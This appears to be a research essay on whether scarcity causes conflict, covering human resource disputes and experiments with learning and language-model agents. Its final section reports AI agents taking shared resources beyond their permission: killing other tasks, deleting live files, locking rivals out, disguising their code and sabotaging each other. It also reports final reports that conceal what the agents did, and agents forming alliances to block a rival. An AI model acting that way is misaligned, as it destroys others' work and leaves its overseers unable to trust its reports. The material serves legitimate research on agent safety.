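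Which rate to use depends on the question. Attacks per encounter measure how an agent treats a rival it meets. But scarcity may cause fights by crowding agents around the few remaining apples, and dividing by encounters would remove that part of the effect, much as controlling for income can remove the effect of heat. Attacks per agent per step include the effect of crowding and adjust for episode length, so they suit the claim better. An experimenter should still publish the number of encounters, because a rise in attacks that comes entirely from crowding calls for a different remedy than a rise in hostility.

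Scarcity also changes how much practice agents get at shooting each other. Agents that often meet at the same few apples have many chances to learn to aim, while agents spread out among plentiful apples may never learn. An experimenter who tests them later could mistake this difference in skill for a difference in willingness to attack. If episodes end early when the apples run out, agents trained under scarcity may also get less training overall, unless the experimenter fixes the number of steps instead of the number of episodes.

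The distinction between the outbreak of a war and its continuation also applies to conflict between agents. Scarcity might provoke the first attack while retaliation accounts for the many that follow, so the log should record first attacks separately from retaliatory ones.

### A test the claim could fail

An experiment that could refute the claim needs at least five levels of supply, because attacks may peak in the middle. In the harvester model, where each of two agents can pick at most half an apple per step, suitable levels would be 0.05, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2 apples per step. Only the highest level is abundant in the strict sense, and attacks should disappear there almost by definition because both agents can pick freely. Comparisons among the other four levels are therefore more informative.

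The experimenter would combine each level of supply with two layouts. In one, apples grow all over the map and both agents can pick at once. In the other, the same number grow on a single tree that only one agent can use at a time. Each combination would also need several removal times, say 0, 25 and 100 steps. A removal time of zero makes the beam harmless, so those runs measure how often agents fire when firing has no effect on the other agent.

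This gives 30 combinations. Each needs many seeds, meaning separate training runs with different random starting points. A thousand episodes played by one trained pair are closer to one observation than to a thousand, because they all reflect whatever that pair happened to learn. About 16 seeds per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the typical variation between seeds. With 20 seeds and three learning algorithms, at least one of which gives its agents a memory, the experiment would take 1,800 training runs. These would take roughly nine days on one graphics processor at about seven minutes each, the estimate given earlier for a run as long as the original, though other algorithms might be slower.

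Before the main training, all the agents should get the same practice at hitting a moving target. After it, they would swap between rich and poor worlds, as proposed earlier, with every pair playing at all five levels of supply. Each agent should also be paired with agents trained with other seeds, since two agents that trained together may have learned patterns of peace or conflict specific to that pair.

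Researchers should fix the main measure before training starts. A good choice would be the rate of aimed shots per agent per step with both agents in play, minus the same rate with the harmless beam. A shot would count as aimed if the rival was in the beam's path or one square away from it.

The experimenter should also name the result that would count against the claim. For example, the claim might require at least 25% more aimed shots at 0.2 apples per step than at 0.8, in both layouts and at both of the longer removal times. If the margin of error excluded an increase that large for two of the three algorithms, the claim would fail as a general law. If the margin included both zero and 25%, the experiment would be inconclusive and need more seeds.

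Other patterns would refute only part of the claim. If attacks peaked at 0.5 and dropped at 0.05, that would show that scarcity increases fighting only up to a point. If agents fought over the single tree as often at 1.2 apples per step as at 0.2, but left each other alone at 1.2 when the apples were spread out, the cause at 1.2 would be the lack of room at the tree, and adding apples would not stop the fighting.

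## Rules that stand between shortage and violence

Two agents that fight over a single apple tree might stop if they took turns picking from it, even if it grew no more apples. Such a rota is an institution, meaning a rule about who may use what, with some means of enforcing it. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the commons*, counts a rule only if most of the people it affects know it, watch each other for breaches and expect violators to be punished. Rules of this kind may help explain why people kill each other in one shortage but take turns in a similar one.

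### Taking turns in Valencia

When Ostrom wrote, farmers around Valencia, on Spain's dry Mediterranean coast, had shared the water of the Turia River under their own rules for at least 550 years, and probably for close to a thousand. In 1435, 84 of them met in a monastery to write down who had a right to water, how they would share it in good and bad years, and what rule-breakers would pay. Water was never abundant, and the river's flow varied greatly. Ostrom quotes a historian who says medieval farmers were "willing to fight in an instant" if they thought their supply was in danger. Fights did break out, but Ostrom judges that there was far less violence than there could have been.

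The rules change with the water supply. In the rare years of declared abundance, farmers take what they need whenever their canal has water in it. Usually water is low, and the farms along each canal take turns, from the head to the tail. On his turn, a farmer may take all he needs, provided he wastes none. If he isn't ready to open his gate, he waits for the next round. In an extreme drought, the crops that most need water get it first. Farmers are expected to shorten their own turns, and as the drought goes on, an elected official called the syndic increasingly decides how long each gate stays open. The farmers agreed on this procedure in advance, so a drought doesn't have to start an argument about who should give way.

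Enforcement takes little effort, because a farmer waiting for water has good reason to watch the one using it. Hired guards patrol as well. Surviving books of fines from nearby Castellón, which had similar rules, list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486, most of them a few pennies or less. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 irrigators each had some 25 chances a year to take water illegally. The books record about 200 such thefts a year, or 0.8% of the chances. The guards must have missed some, but even if the true rate was four times as high, farmers passed up about 97% of their chances.

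Ostrom thinks small fines work because most farmers are willing to obey as long as others do. Catching a thief reassures them that they aren't the only ones obeying, while a heavy fine on a normally honest farmer in a desperate year would cause resentment. She found eight features in the long-lived systems she studied, the last of them only in larger systems:

| Design principle | In Valencia |
|---|---|
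| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | The right to water belongs to particular plots of land |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Separate rules for abundance, low water and drought |
| Users can help change the rules | Farmers meet every two or three years and elect officials |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Guards report to the syndic, who must farm land on the canal |
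| Penalties that start small and grow | Fines depend on how serious the offence is |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | A water court meets every Thursday, without lawyers |
| Outside authorities let users organise | Each canal's farmers run their own affairs |
| Larger systems have several layers | The syndics of seven canals decide together when to declare low water |

Ostrom called this list of principles speculative and did not claim that a lasting institution needs all of them. In a later review of 33 cases that other scholars had studied, she found strong or moderate support for the principles in three-quarters of the cases. The principles are about whether institutions last and people obey them, so they are only indirect evidence about violence. Supply has also mattered in Valencia, where a large dam has evened out the river's flow since 1951 and farmers have needed the drought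 procedure less often.

### Rivers that cross borders

States that share a river have no weekly water court to settle their disputes, and early writers on environmental security expected shortages to lead to "water wars". Selby and colleagues report negligible evidence of such wars and conclude that water is associated with cooperation between states much more often than with conflict. Some studies have found more militarised disputes over water among countries that are short of it, but Selby and colleagues reject these studies because they typically count disputes about navigation, in which shortage plays no part.

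It's hard to know how much of this peace is due to treaties. A dry country can import grain instead of using its own water to grow it, which eases the shortage without any agreement about the river. Peace can also coexist with great inequality. On many shared rivers, one powerful state controls most of the water and the others don't fight it, which researchers call hydro-hegemony. In a simple tally of cooperative and violent events, a meeting where a weak state accepted a poor share would count as cooperation.

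The record is worse within countries, where people often fight over the rules themselves, as in the disputes over dams and evictions described earlier. Selby and colleagues note that violent takeovers of water typically happen where it is relatively abundant. A rule that settles who gets the water can therefore cause violence if one side imposes it at the other's expense.

### Twenty disputes, seven of them violent

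Ide (2015), in *Why do conflicts over scarce renewable resources turn violent?*, compared 20 disputes over scarce land, water, fish or forest. All took place after 1989 in remote rural parts of poorer countries. Seven turned violent. Ide gave each case a score of 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1 for violence and for each of four conditions:

- **Negative othering:** the groups see each other as a threat to their existence or as vastly inferior.
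- **High power differences:** one group has much more wealth, force, or legal and political backing.
- **External appropriation:** outsiders such as companies or the state have recently taken more of the resource.
- **Recent political change:** the political system or the laws about the resource have changed in the last five years or so.

The method, fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, is used to find combinations of conditions that are enough to produce an outcome. A case's score on a combination is its lowest score on any condition in it. Suppose a case scores 0.67 on othering, 0.33 on high power differences and 1 on political change. Its score for roughly equal power, meaning the absence of high power differences, is 1 − 0.33 = 0.67, so it scores 0.67 on the combination of othering, roughly equal power and political change.

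If a combination is enough to cause violence, cases should not score higher on it than they do on violence. With x for a case's score on the combination and y for its score on violence, the method measures this as

consistency = Σ min(x, y) / Σ x,

which equals 1 if the rule has no exceptions. Dividing by Σ y instead gives the coverage, or how much of the violence the combination accounts for.

Ide found that violence followed when negative othering and roughly equal power coincided with either political change or external appropriation. This pattern fits five of the seven violent cases and none of the 13 others (consistency 0.89, coverage 0.67). When Ide reran the analysis with different cases, thresholds and extra conditions, othering and roughly equal power appeared every time, and political change nearly every time. The result for external appropriation was unstable and depended heavily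 on one case, Guadalcanal in the Solomon Islands.

It is surprising that equal power should be dangerous, since many researchers expect marginalised groups to be the ones that turn violent. One explanation is that a much weaker side usually gives way to avoid a fight it would lose.

Southern Oromiya in Ethiopia illustrates the full combination. Several herding peoples of similar strength had a long history of fighting and mistrust, and severe droughts in the 1980s made water and pasture scarcer. In the early 1990s, a new federal government replaced the communist regime. It promoted commercial farming, weakened the traditional ways of settling disputes, and tried to fix boundaries between the groups' territories. Fighting then intensified, particularly around wells and grazing land. Clear boundaries are the first of Ostrom's principles, but trying to draw them here made matters worse, perhaps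 because the state drew them and because herders in a dry region need to move.

The formula doesn't explain why Southern Pará in Brazil and Tonle Sap in Cambodia turned violent although one side was much stronger. The violence in both places came mainly from one side, so Ide suggests that the formula applies only to two-sided fighting. Ide also compared each place with similar cases that stayed peaceful. People in Southern Pará had few ways to make a living without land, while the disputed forest in Dir Kohistan, Pakistan, provided only extra income. Cambodia was just emerging from decades of civil war and had a weak state, while the authorities kept control in the Galápagos Islands and in Koshi Tappu, Nepal.

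All 20 disputes involved scarcity, so the comparison can't show whether scarcity itself increases the risk of violence. It does show that scarcity alone is not enough to cause violence, because 13 stayed largely peaceful. Ide had no case with hostility and equal power but neither of the two triggers, so we don't know whether a trigger is needed. Ide also did not score whether the groups had a rota, a court or guards. The evidence about institutions is therefore indirect and comes from political change and the comparisons of state strength.

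### What experts rank above climate

For *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (2019), Mach, Kraan and colleagues interviewed 11 leading researchers for six to eight hours each and then brought them together for two days. The group included Marshall Burke and Halvard Buhaug, who had been on opposite sides of the dispute about heat and African wars. Each expert ranked 16 possible causes of armed conflict within countries over the past century.

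The experts judged four causes particularly influential: low economic and social development, weak states, inequality between groups, and a recent history of violence. They were more certain about weak states and inequality than about the other two. Poverty, for example, is one of the best predictors of civil war, but they were unsure whether it causes war directly or reflects some other cause. They ranked climate near the bottom, and their best estimates were that it had influenced between 3% and 20% of conflict risk.

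This ranking supports the view that political and social conditions matter more than climate, but climate isn't the same as scarcity. Economic shocks and dependence on natural resources, which are closer to scarcity, were listed separately. The experts ranked them well below the top four factors but thought climate affects them more. They also thought a shortage could increase the risk of conflict, encourage people to cooperate so that everyone gets a fair share, or reduce fighting because people have to spend more time finding food.

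### When shortage breaks the rules

Even if good institutions prevent violence, scarcity might still cause it by destroying them. *Directions for Research on Climate and Conflict* (Mach, Adger and colleagues, 2020) reports that researchers expect economic shocks from climate to worsen inequality and disrupt cooperative bargains between groups. A shrinking economy can also destabilise the state, according to the review *The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk*. Powerful people can also respond to shortage by rewriting the rules, as Mauritania's elite did with its land law in one of Homer-Dixon's cases.

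Suppose, with made-up numbers, that fighting breaks out in 5% of districts that have a working water court and in 50% of those that don't. In normal years, 10% of districts have no working court, but drought increases this to 30%. Drought therefore nearly doubles the risk of fighting across all districts, from 9.5% to 18.5%. A researcher who compared only districts with working courts would wrongly conclude that drought made no difference, which is the same mistake as controlling for income when asking whether heat causes war.

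However, institutions seem to be partly independent of scarcity. The experts in the 2019 assessment thought climate had relatively little effect on the four main causes of conflict, including weak states and inequality. In Southern Oromiya, the old customs for settling disputes weakened after a change of government. Scarcity can also strengthen institutions by giving people a reason to have them. Valencia's farmers drop the rota when water is abundant. People may make rules for shortages that are regular enough to plan for, but the rules may break down when a shortage is sudden or more severe than they allow for.

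### Sovereigns and kings among learned agents

Researchers have tried several kinds of rule on learned agents. *Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019) draws on Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who argued that people escape constant war by submitting to a sovereign with the power to punish. Long gave reinforcement learners some awareness of how their opponents were learning and let them set up a sovereign by majority vote, which then altered their rewards. With these additions, the agents learned to cooperate in a social dilemma called the Civilization Game. Long designed both the vote and the sovereign's powers, so the only part of the arrangement that emerged from learning was the agents' willingness to submit. The study aimed to compare these agents with ordinary learners, not to compare scarcity with abundance.

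In GovSim, a 2024 simulation, language-model agents with equal roles shared a renewable resource for up to 12 rounds. The starting stock was fixed, and no central authority limited how much the agents took. They could discuss limits of their own, but most models of the time exhausted the resource.

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, adapted this idea to study unequal power. Four copies of one model share a pool that starts at $120. Whatever they leave doubles after each round, up to a maximum of $120, and the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. In the equal game, each agent may take up to $30 per round. In the boss game, one agent has the same limit but moves last, after seeing what the others took. A king also moves last and may take everything that is left. In the final version, the king also announces the size of the pool to the others and may lie about it. The table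 gives the share of five runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds, for six of the eleven models:

| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With equal power, these models did far better than most models in GovSim. Newer models can't fully explain the difference, since GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also date from 2024. Borah's payoffs make restraint easier. In each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains in the pool. An agent that takes another $3 therefore gains 1 point but loses 0.75, a net gain of only 0.25, while the group loses 2.

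The same arithmetic suggests that the kings' greed was short-sighted. Suppose the other three agents take $15 each, leaving $75. A king that takes all $75 earns 25 points and ends the game. If it takes only $15, it earns 20 points and the pool grows back to $120, so it can do this for 12 rounds and earn 240 points. GPT-4o mini's kings took 96% of what was left on average, and the pool collapsed almost at once.

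Borah imposed the roles and kept the starting pool and its growth the same in all four games, so the study varied the rules but not the supply. Agents couldn't attack each other, so it measured overharvesting rather than violence. This may explain why unequal power looks harmful here, while in Ide's cases large differences in power usually went with peace. The weaker agents couldn't resist, so a king could ruin the resource without a fight.

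### Trust without a ruler

The agents in *In Trust We Survive*, which clashed less often over the same spots on a resource grid, had neither a ruler nor a shared rule. Each agent keeps a number between −1 and 1 that stands for how much it trusts its surroundings. After every step, the number changes by

αs − βd + γ(T̄ − T),

where s measures how favourable the latest outcome was, d measures harm or unfairness, T is current trust, T̄ is its long-term average, and α, β and γ are fixed weights. When trust is high and conditions are stable, the agent mostly sticks to what has worked. Otherwise it experiments more. It doesn't need to recognise other agents or talk to them, and its only reward is its own harvest.

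The designers built in the trust mechanism, but the agents learned restraint without a reward for cooperating. The grid experiment used only one setting of supply. In a second game, four agents live on the floors of a tower, and a platform with four units of food, just enough for all of them, stops at the top floor first. The agents at the top have an advantage much like that of Borah's kings, but they did not keep their position, because the researchers reassigned the floors at random. Despite this advantage, most agents survived, and cooperation recovered even after the researchers had forced agents to be greedy for long periods.

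A shortage could undermine this kind of trust even among agents that have done nothing wrong. An agent may interpret a bare patch nearby as a sign of harm, whether a rival stripped it or the food stopped growing.

Agents have also developed something like property without an outside rule, by force in the commons game and peacefully under one of Gallego's programs. Gallego's experiment comes closest to showing that a way of dividing a resource can prevent conflict without a change in supply, although its agents all shared one goal.

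### Crossing supply with rules

None of these experiments varies both supply and rules, so they can't show whether a rule would stop scarcity from increasing attacks. The harvester model gives some idea of what to expect, because an expected fine (the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught) works like the fixed cost of an attack. With an expected fine of more than 5 apples, attacking isn't worthwhile at any supply. With an expected fine of 3 apples, attacking is still worthwhile at supplies between 0.3 and about 0.63 apples per step. A weak rule could therefore prevent attacks when apples are plentiful or very scarce, but fail in between.

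Better monitoring allows smaller penalties, as in Valencia. A fine of just over 6 apples deters every attack if guards catch four attackers in five, but the fine must exceed 20 apples if they catch only one in four. An agent with few apples may be unable to pay either fine. Banning attackers from the orchard avoids this problem, because they lose a share of whatever the orchard produces instead of paying from what they have. When guards catch four in five, a ban of 30 steps makes attacking unprofitable at every supply level. But if an agent will starve unless it attacks, neither a fine nor a ban is likely to stop it.

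A direct test would add rules to the experiment proposed in the previous section. At each level of supply, some pairs of agents would have no rule, some would face a fine for hitting a rival, and some would have to take turns at the tree. If attacks increased with scarcity only among the pairs without a rule, the rules would have blocked the effect of scarcity. If attacks increased by the same amount in every group, rules would reduce fighting without changing how agents respond to scarcity. To test whether scarcity also makes agents abandon rules, the experimenter could let larger groups vote on whether to abolish the fine and see whether they abolish it more often when apples are scarce.

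## Judging whether competition on shared machines will escalate

Shared computers have rules for managing competition. A job queue determines whose program runs next, and a file lock makes other programs wait while one is using a file. But an agent with enough access can often override these rules. Developers now let language-model agents write and run code on real machines, often with permission to stop programs and delete files. An agent that attacks another's work can destroy days of computing or shut down a service that people rely on.

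### Taking a resource that another task is using

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CLASHBENCH*, tested how often agents do this. In each of their 268 cases, an agent is asked to do a task that needs a resource another task is already using. In one case, a user asks for a training job on a GPU (the kind of chip most AI work runs on), but another program has filled its memory. The agent can stop that program, but nobody has told it who owns the program or whether it has permission to stop it. Xie and colleagues say the agent should ideally look for a way to do its own task without disturbing the other and, if there is none, explain the problem and let the user decide.

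The team tested 17 models in three harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and carry out its commands. In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its task and the existing task failed. The rate ranged from 25.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61.2% for Qwen3.8-Max. An AI judge that read the full record of each run found deliberate interference in 57.1%. This figure is higher partly because it includes failed attempts to take the resource.

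Most of the agents that interfered had recognised the conflict. Agents explicitly recognised it in 64.7% of runs and interfered in 68.5% of those, compared with 36.1% of the rest. In 31.9% of the successful deliberate takeovers that the researchers checked, the agent's final report claimed success without mentioning the conflict or what the agent had done about it. One agent cancelled a team's recurring meeting to free a room for a client, then reported only that it had booked the room and sent the invitations.

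The kind of resource made a large difference:

| What the two tasks compete for | Deliberate interference | Agent succeeded and existing task failed |
|---|---|---|
| A name only one can hold, such as a port or a fixed file path | 84.0% | 48.6% |
| Shared files or settings that a newcomer can overwrite | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| A lock or reservation | 52.5% | 54.5% |
| An exhausted quota, such as disk space or GPU memory | 51.0% | 46.5% |
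| Capacity they can share more thinly, such as processor time | 27.3% | 13.9% |

Agents interfered most over names, such as port numbers, even though a computer can have thousands of unused ports while two programs compete for one. They interfered least when both tasks could keep running at a lower speed. This difference appeared in all 30 tested combinations of model and harness. The cases also involved different tasks, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of exclusivity. Locks are also exclusive, but agents interfered with them about as often as with quotas.

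Two tasks compete for a quota only if their combined needs exceed it. If one task holds 50 gigabytes of GPU memory and another needs 40, they conflict on an 80-gigabyte GPU but not on a 100-gigabyte one. Unlike a conflict over a port, this conflict ends if someone buys more memory.

The main results can't show how much a shortage increases interference, because no agent faced the same task with the resource free. Xie and colleagues confirmed that the second task would succeed if the resource were free, but only to check that each case worked. An agent would have little reason to stop a program that wasn't in its way, so interference would probably be far rarer without a shortage, though perhaps not absent if agents delete files they mistake for leftovers. A better test would vary the amount of GPU memory in steps and count how often agents stop the existing program.

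Xie and colleagues also added a sentence asking agents to avoid affecting existing work. This reduced deliberate interference by about 7 percentage points, to 49.9%. Telling agents that they could stop other programs if necessary increased interference by about 8 points. The effect of the request to spare existing work varied widely between models. With Claude Sonnet 5, it cut interference over names from 61% to 20%, and over quotas from 18% to 1%. With GLM-4.7 in the same harness, it cut interference over names only from 90% to 85%. A written rule without enforcement may therefore work well for one model and hardly at all for another.

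These rates don't predict how often agents damage other work in ordinary use, since every case contained a conflict by design. They can show whether an agent attacks first, but not whether the conflict then escalates, because the existing task was an ordinary program that couldn't retaliate.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents could respond to attacks. Three copies of the same Claude model each had their own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and shared access to a fourth, which ran the server side of a Python application. Each agent was told to move that code to a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. The researchers watched for four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model.

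The agents began by only following their users' instructions, but with every model they quickly assumed that their rivals were impeding them on purpose. The conflict escalated as they sabotaged one another and protected their own work with increasingly aggressive methods. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out of the shared machine and disguised their own code.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

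- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent refused to continue.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a way to settle the matter.
- **Not settled:** the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

Episodes with Mythos 5 ended in a truce 98% of the time, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. In many truces, agents worked out that their rivals had conflicting orders rather than hostile intentions. They then apologised, removed their sabotage and asked a human to intervene.

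The 98% figure describes only how the episodes ended. In some of the Mythos 5 episodes, one agent won by locking out the others, then reversed this to agree on a truce. On a live system, customers might already have lost service by then. Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful actions more quickly.

A truce between agents may not give their users what they asked for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which programming language ran the application best. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their own users' instructions.

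The conflict came from incompatible goals, not a shortage of resources. Each agent had its own machine, but the agents had contradictory orders about the same live application. Each user wanted it in a different language, and it could not run in all three at once, however much memory or processing power the agents had.

The researchers did not run the same experiment with compatible orders. The nearest comparison is another experiment of theirs, in which up to 80 agents built a computer game together in a shared codebase. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 coordinated badly there too. Their changes often conflicted, but Anthropic reports that the agents then abandoned them, and doesn't mention sabotage. This suggests that the incompatible orders mattered, although the game-building agents also had a forum to talk in.

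### Overload without attack

In another experiment, Anthropic's agents were short of capacity but did not attack each other. They had to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. The requests left little room for anyone, but each agent was trying to get its own jobs through rather than disable a rival.

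Anthropic attributes failures like this to agents behaving similarly when they run on the same model and face the same situation. Similar agents can also create unnecessary shortages. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their separate lines of work the same name, even though they had a practically unlimited choice of names.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, studied overload with a fixed computing budget. Five agents shared 20 units of computing power per round, and each could request between 2 and 8. If their requests added up to more than 20, the server reduced everyone's share. An agent that requested x units then received

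x · (20 / total requests)².

If all five agents request 4 units, each gets 4. If one raises its request to 8, total requests rise to 24, and that agent gets about 5.6 units while the others get about 2.8 each. If all five request 8, each gets only 2. An agent that cares only about its own share should request 8 whatever the others do, so the agents face a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Huang and colleagues tried three versions of the instructions. One put the quality of the agent's own work first, another put staying within the budget first, and a third gave both goals without ranking them. The agents overloaded the server under all three, though less severely when the instructions did not put their own work first. Some refused to lower their requests and relied on others to do so.

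The agents couldn't disable each other, so this dilemma led to overload instead of attacks. In the experiment with incompatible orders, agents had plenty of computing power and could lock each other out.

### Six conditions for escalation

These experiments suggest six conditions that make escalation more likely. Researchers have not varied them one at a time in the same setting, so some are much better supported than others.

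Competition over an exclusive resource is the best-supported cause of first attacks. Agents interfered three times as often over names as over capacity they could share more thinly, and agents with incompatible orders fought over a single application. The evidence that exclusivity also causes escalation is more limited because it comes mainly from that one experiment.

Escalation requires, almost by definition, the power to disable a rival. We know less about how the amount of power matters, since every agent in the benchmark had enough to stop the existing task. Among Bejjani and colleagues' evolving agents, attacks became less frequent when each attack did less damage. Escalation also requires more than one side to have this power. If only one does, the likely result is a takeover without retaliation.

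Unclear ownership could lead an agent to treat active work as abandoned. Xie and colleagues describe an agent that replaced a live audio recording after calling it a "stale" placeholder, although the file had been growing. Another agent stopped two active training jobs after calling the memory they were using "stale GPU allocations".

An agent that finds a lock has some reason to doubt that anyone is still using it, because agents do sometimes leave locks behind. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 600 tasks in which information from other agents conflicted with the facts. Even the leading models failed more than 58% of the closing steps, often because they forgot to release a shared lock or hand over a task.

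The evidence that unclear ownership causes attacks is only suggestive. Agents deliberately interfered less often with locks, which show that someone has claimed the resource, than with names, which may not. But the existing task failed at least as often in the lock cases. A simple test would be to attach an owner's name and contact address to half of the existing tasks and check whether agents spare those tasks more often.

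There is moderate evidence that misread intent contributes to escalation. Agents with incompatible orders wrongly assumed hostility before they escalated, and many made peace after they understood each other's instructions. However, the models that reached this understanding may just have been better negotiators. Abdurahman and colleagues tested the idea more directly and found that telling agents another group threatened them made hostile acts more frequent. Agents that conceal their takeovers may make misreading more likely, because the owner of a stopped program has to guess what happened.

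A first-mover advantage gives an agent a reason to attack even if it prefers peace. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested four language models in a game with no shared resource. In each period, two agents chose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The outcomes were ranked as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the worst outcome for an agent was to stay peaceful while the other attacked.

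The game changed little from one version to the next, but the results differed considerably:

| Version of the game | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, length unknown | 65% |
| Three agents, length unknown | 81.3% |
| Two agents who know there are ten periods | 100% |
| Two agents who can send each other messages, length unknown | 42.5% |

In the basic version, 51 of the 52 games that ended in an attack did so in the first period. One GPT-5 agent reasoned that attacking "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". This shows that agents can attack out of caution even when nothing is scarce. But it is weak evidence about the effect of a first-mover advantage, because every version rewarded striking first. The game also ended too soon to show escalation, which requires at least one reply.

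The effect of messages is better established because Chupilkin compared games with and without them. Messages may have corrected mistaken fears, but agents also used them to make promises and propose rules. The messages' success fits Fearon's view that sides fight when they fail to reach a bargain or to trust one.

The last condition is the absence of an arbiter, someone with the authority to decide who gets the resource. Human institutions make it plausible that escalation is more likely without one, but the evidence from agents is weak. In Xie and colleagues' benchmark, agents interfered before the user had made a decision in 65.6% of the runs where they reported the conflict, and only 19.4% of those runs ended with the agent leaving the choice to the user. An arbiter is unlikely to help if agents act before the arbiter can respond.

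Huang and colleagues tested mediation by asking three agents with clashing cultural rules to plan a festival. With a mediator, all three runs reached a high level of agreement. Without one, only one run in three did, and not consistently. This evidence is limited because there were few runs and the mediator judged its own success by scoring how well the agents agreed. The mediator could also only suggest compromises, while an arbiter can impose a decision.

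### Applying the conditions to three hypothetical deployments

The following three deployments are invented, but their features are common on shared machines.

Suppose eight agents train models on two GPUs, and each job needs a whole GPU. Jobs wait in a queue, and a scheduler decides whose runs next. Each agent has a separate account and can't stop anyone else's jobs.

**Few GPUs without a queue.** The same eight agents share the same two GPUs and one administrator account. A job runs if a GPU is free, and any agent can stop any job.

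Each of three agents has more GPUs than it can use. All three can change the same production system (a live system that customers use), and each has orders to install a different version of it.

| Condition | Support as a cause of conflict | Few GPUs, queue | Few GPUs, no queue | Ample GPUs, contested system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive resource | Strong for first attacks | Yes, but the scheduler assigns it | Yes | Yes |
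| Power to disable a rival | Strong | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unclear ownership | Suggestive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Misread intent | Moderate | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |
| First-mover advantage | Weak | Little | Yes | Yes |
| No arbiter | Weak | No | Yes | Yes |

Supply per agent would be a poor predictor of escalation here. The first two deployments have the same shortage, but only the one without a queue lets the agents attack. The deployment with ample GPUs still meets all six conditions.

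With a queue, the main danger is overload. The GPUs can serve only a quarter of the agents at once. Johnson's more sophisticated agents began to overload a resource more than simple ones did when it could serve only about half of them. The agents may also flood the scheduler with requests, as agents did in Anthropic's job-queue experiment. Limiting how often each agent can send requests would prevent this flooding without adding GPUs.

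The queue must also be hard to manipulate. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, three agents waited for a limited number of cheap GPU hours. An agent that had finished one stage of its job could move another agent to the front. When promotions were free, two agents tended to promote each other in turn, and the third could not finish its job. One of the two described its choice as "Creating an ally". Charging $80 for each promotion made the alliance temporary and reduced these failures. The agents effectively blocked a rival while obeying the rules and without damaging anyone's work.

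Without a queue, a first attack is much more likely. Two agents hold the GPUs and six are waiting. If each waiting agent had a 51% chance of interfering, the average for exhausted quotas in the benchmark, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − (1 − 0.51)⁶ ≈ 99%.

At Claude Sonnet 5's rate of about 18%, the chance is still 69%. At the 1% rate the same model had after being asked to spare existing work, it falls to about 6%. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because the benchmark was a stress test and the agents might not act independently. Copies of one model tend to behave alike, so several might interfere at once or none at all.

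What happens after the first attack is less certain. An agent whose job disappears might assume a fault caused this, restart the job and find another agent using the GPU. It could then stop the other agent's job, perhaps without knowing that the other agent had attacked first. The conflict would escalate if the agents also began locking each other out or disguising their programs.

Scarcity is a cause of conflict in this deployment. Going from two GPUs to eight would let all the jobs run and remove the main reason to attack. A queue with separate accounts would take away the agents' means of fighting over the GPUs, though the shortage would remain.

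The contested production system is the most likely to escalate, because the agents' orders remain incompatible even when every agent has all the computing power it needs. Each agent can undo its rivals' work and may see their ordinary work as sabotage. Which model the agents run on could make a large difference. Judging by Anthropic's experiment, Mythos 5 agents would probably reach a truce, but they might lock each other out first. Agents running older models would be more likely to keep fighting until one won.

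The simplest remedy is to have one person choose the version and give only one agent permission to install it. The other agents could still prepare their versions on separate machines. If all three agents keep their access and their orders, adding GPUs might worsen the conflict by letting them rebuild and reinstall their versions faster.
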